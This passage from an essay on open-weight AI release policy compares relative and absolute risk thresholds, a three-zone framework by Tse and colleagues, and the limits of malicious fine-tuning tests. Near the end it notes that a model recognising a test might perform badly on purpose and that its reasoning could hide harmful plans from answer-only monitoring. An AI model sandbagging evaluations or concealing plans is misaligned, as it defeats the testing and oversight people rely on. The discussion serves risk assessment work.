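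This baseline also lets risk build up. On ExploitBench, the leading open model's score rose from 24.4 percent in June to 32.2 in July, 54.4 in August and 74.7 in November. Each of those models was behind the best closed models when it came out, so developers could have followed Moonshot's rule while the score tripled. OpenAI had warned of this in the gpt-oss study, which advises developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of small steps takes open models to the High or Critical level.

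### Meta's mixture of the two rules

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 sorted models into three risk levels. Meta would release a model at the moderate level, withhold one at the high level, and stop developing one at the critical level. A high-risk model would give significant help towards a catastrophic scenario, and a critical-risk model would "uniquely enable" one.

The word "uniquely" made a seemingly absolute rule relative. A new model could not uniquely enable an attack that another company's model already made possible. Meta also reasoned in relative terms when it published its Code World Model, an open-weight programming model, reporting that it posed no frontier risks beyond those already present among AI systems.

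Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which is in its second version, appears to have replaced the 2025 document. Tse and colleagues cite the newer framework as evidence that developers admit they lack good methods for monitoring open-weight models after release.

### A lower line for open weights

In their November 2026 framework for Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They borrow theirs from a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. They argue that an open model should count as crossing a line at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

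One reason is that others can make an open model more capable after its release. The developer of a closed model can assess the system as it runs, with its safeguards in place, while the developer of an open model has to consider the most capable system that a well-resourced group could build from the weights.

Another consideration is the range of users, from people who never modify a model to teams with resources comparable to the developer's own. Publishing the weights gives all of them access at once. The least skilled can then download any unsafe version that a more skilled team shares.

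Developers should avoid counting the risk of malicious fine-tuning twice. Suppose the limit for closed models is a score of 50, and an open model scores 40 as released and 55 after malicious fine-tuning. A developer who tests only the released version needs a lower limit, perhaps 35. A developer who tests the fine-tuned version can keep the limit at 50 and will still withhold the model. That developer should lower the limit only to allow for the lack of monitoring, or for training that the testers hadn't thought of.

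Tse and colleagues also let the threshold vary with social resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Their examples include screening DNA orders and strengthening computer security. A model that could help someone make a virus would be less dangerous where every DNA supplier screens its orders, so the same capability might be acceptable in one society but not in another. Open release can itself improve resilience if defenders adapt faster than attackers.

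This makes sense for assessing risk, but it is difficult to apply to a release. Weights published in one country are available in every country, including those where suppliers check nothing. A developer would have to judge by the weakest defences an attacker could reach, not by those of its own country. Resilience can also decline after a release, for example if a government stops enforcing DNA screening, and by then the developer can't withdraw the model.

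The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have modified for harm | Publishes the weights with documentation and follows reports of the effects |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and by sites that host the model | Releases in stages, gives access to vetted researchers, or offers the model as a service while it decides about the weights |
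| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, because a developer can no longer check users or filter requests once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues suggest restricted access as a substitute for these controls. Their example is GLM-5.3, which vetted partners tested before Z.ai published the weights two weeks later. Such a stage protects the public only if the partners' findings can stop publication, or if defenders get enough done before the weights are public.

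The framework gives no numerical cutoffs for placing a model in a zone. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" that combines the model's ability, its possible users, the setting and society's resilience, so two assessors could easily agree on every test result and still choose different zones.

The framework is more specific about how much testing to do. A model that surpasses the best closed models should get the most intensive tests and an outside audit. One that matches them should get standard tests, and one well below them needs only a simpler evaluation. This saves effort on weak models, but it has the same drawback as Moonshot's rule. As closed models improve, a model that once needed standard tests could qualify for the simpler evaluation without becoming any safer.

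### Why a passed test can mislead

A test in which researchers try and fail to make a model dangerous shows only what those researchers could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes several limits of its own attempt. The training data for hacking included many cryptography puzzles but no real zero-days, and the model worked through simple software. The researchers also didn't retrain the model on the biological documents they had filtered out, though doing so might have improved it further.

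Malicious fine-tuning had little effect on gpt-oss's hacking ability, but it may have more effect on other models. OpenAI attributed most of gpt-oss's hacking failures to general weaknesses that are much less pronounced in newer models.

Results also depend on how many attempts testers allow. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 percent of the professional capture-the-flag set. That may be affordable for a rich attacker who is working on their own machines to find flaws in public source code. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention. A developer that allows only a dozen attempts may underestimate the danger from an attacker who can make hundreds.

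Saturated benchmarks weaken both relative and absolute rules. GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so no later model can beat it, and Moonshot's relative rule can no longer block a release based on that test. Virology tests are little more useful for an absolute rule, because the leading open models all outscore the experts.

A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose. Training it to succeed at the test, as OpenAI did, probably gives some protection, because this rewards it for doing its best. Tse and colleagues also want developers to disclose whether they monitor a model's full reasoning or only its final answers, since the reasoning could include harmful plans that don't show in the answers.

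Even an accurate test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, the training methods, the tools the model can use or how they release it. But once weights are published, anyone can make such changes, and they have no duty to test the result or tell the developer.

A developer could allow for further training by leaving a margin between a model's score and the limit. Such training added 30 points to GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score in two months and about 42 points to Kimi K3's in roughly three. If the limit were 60, a 30-point margin would rule out releasing any model that scored above 30, and a 42-point margin would rule out any that scored above 18. GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4, could be released only under the smaller margin. Margins that size would be larger than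 needed to guard against most criminals, who lack the computing budgets behind both gains, but might be about right for guarding against a government.
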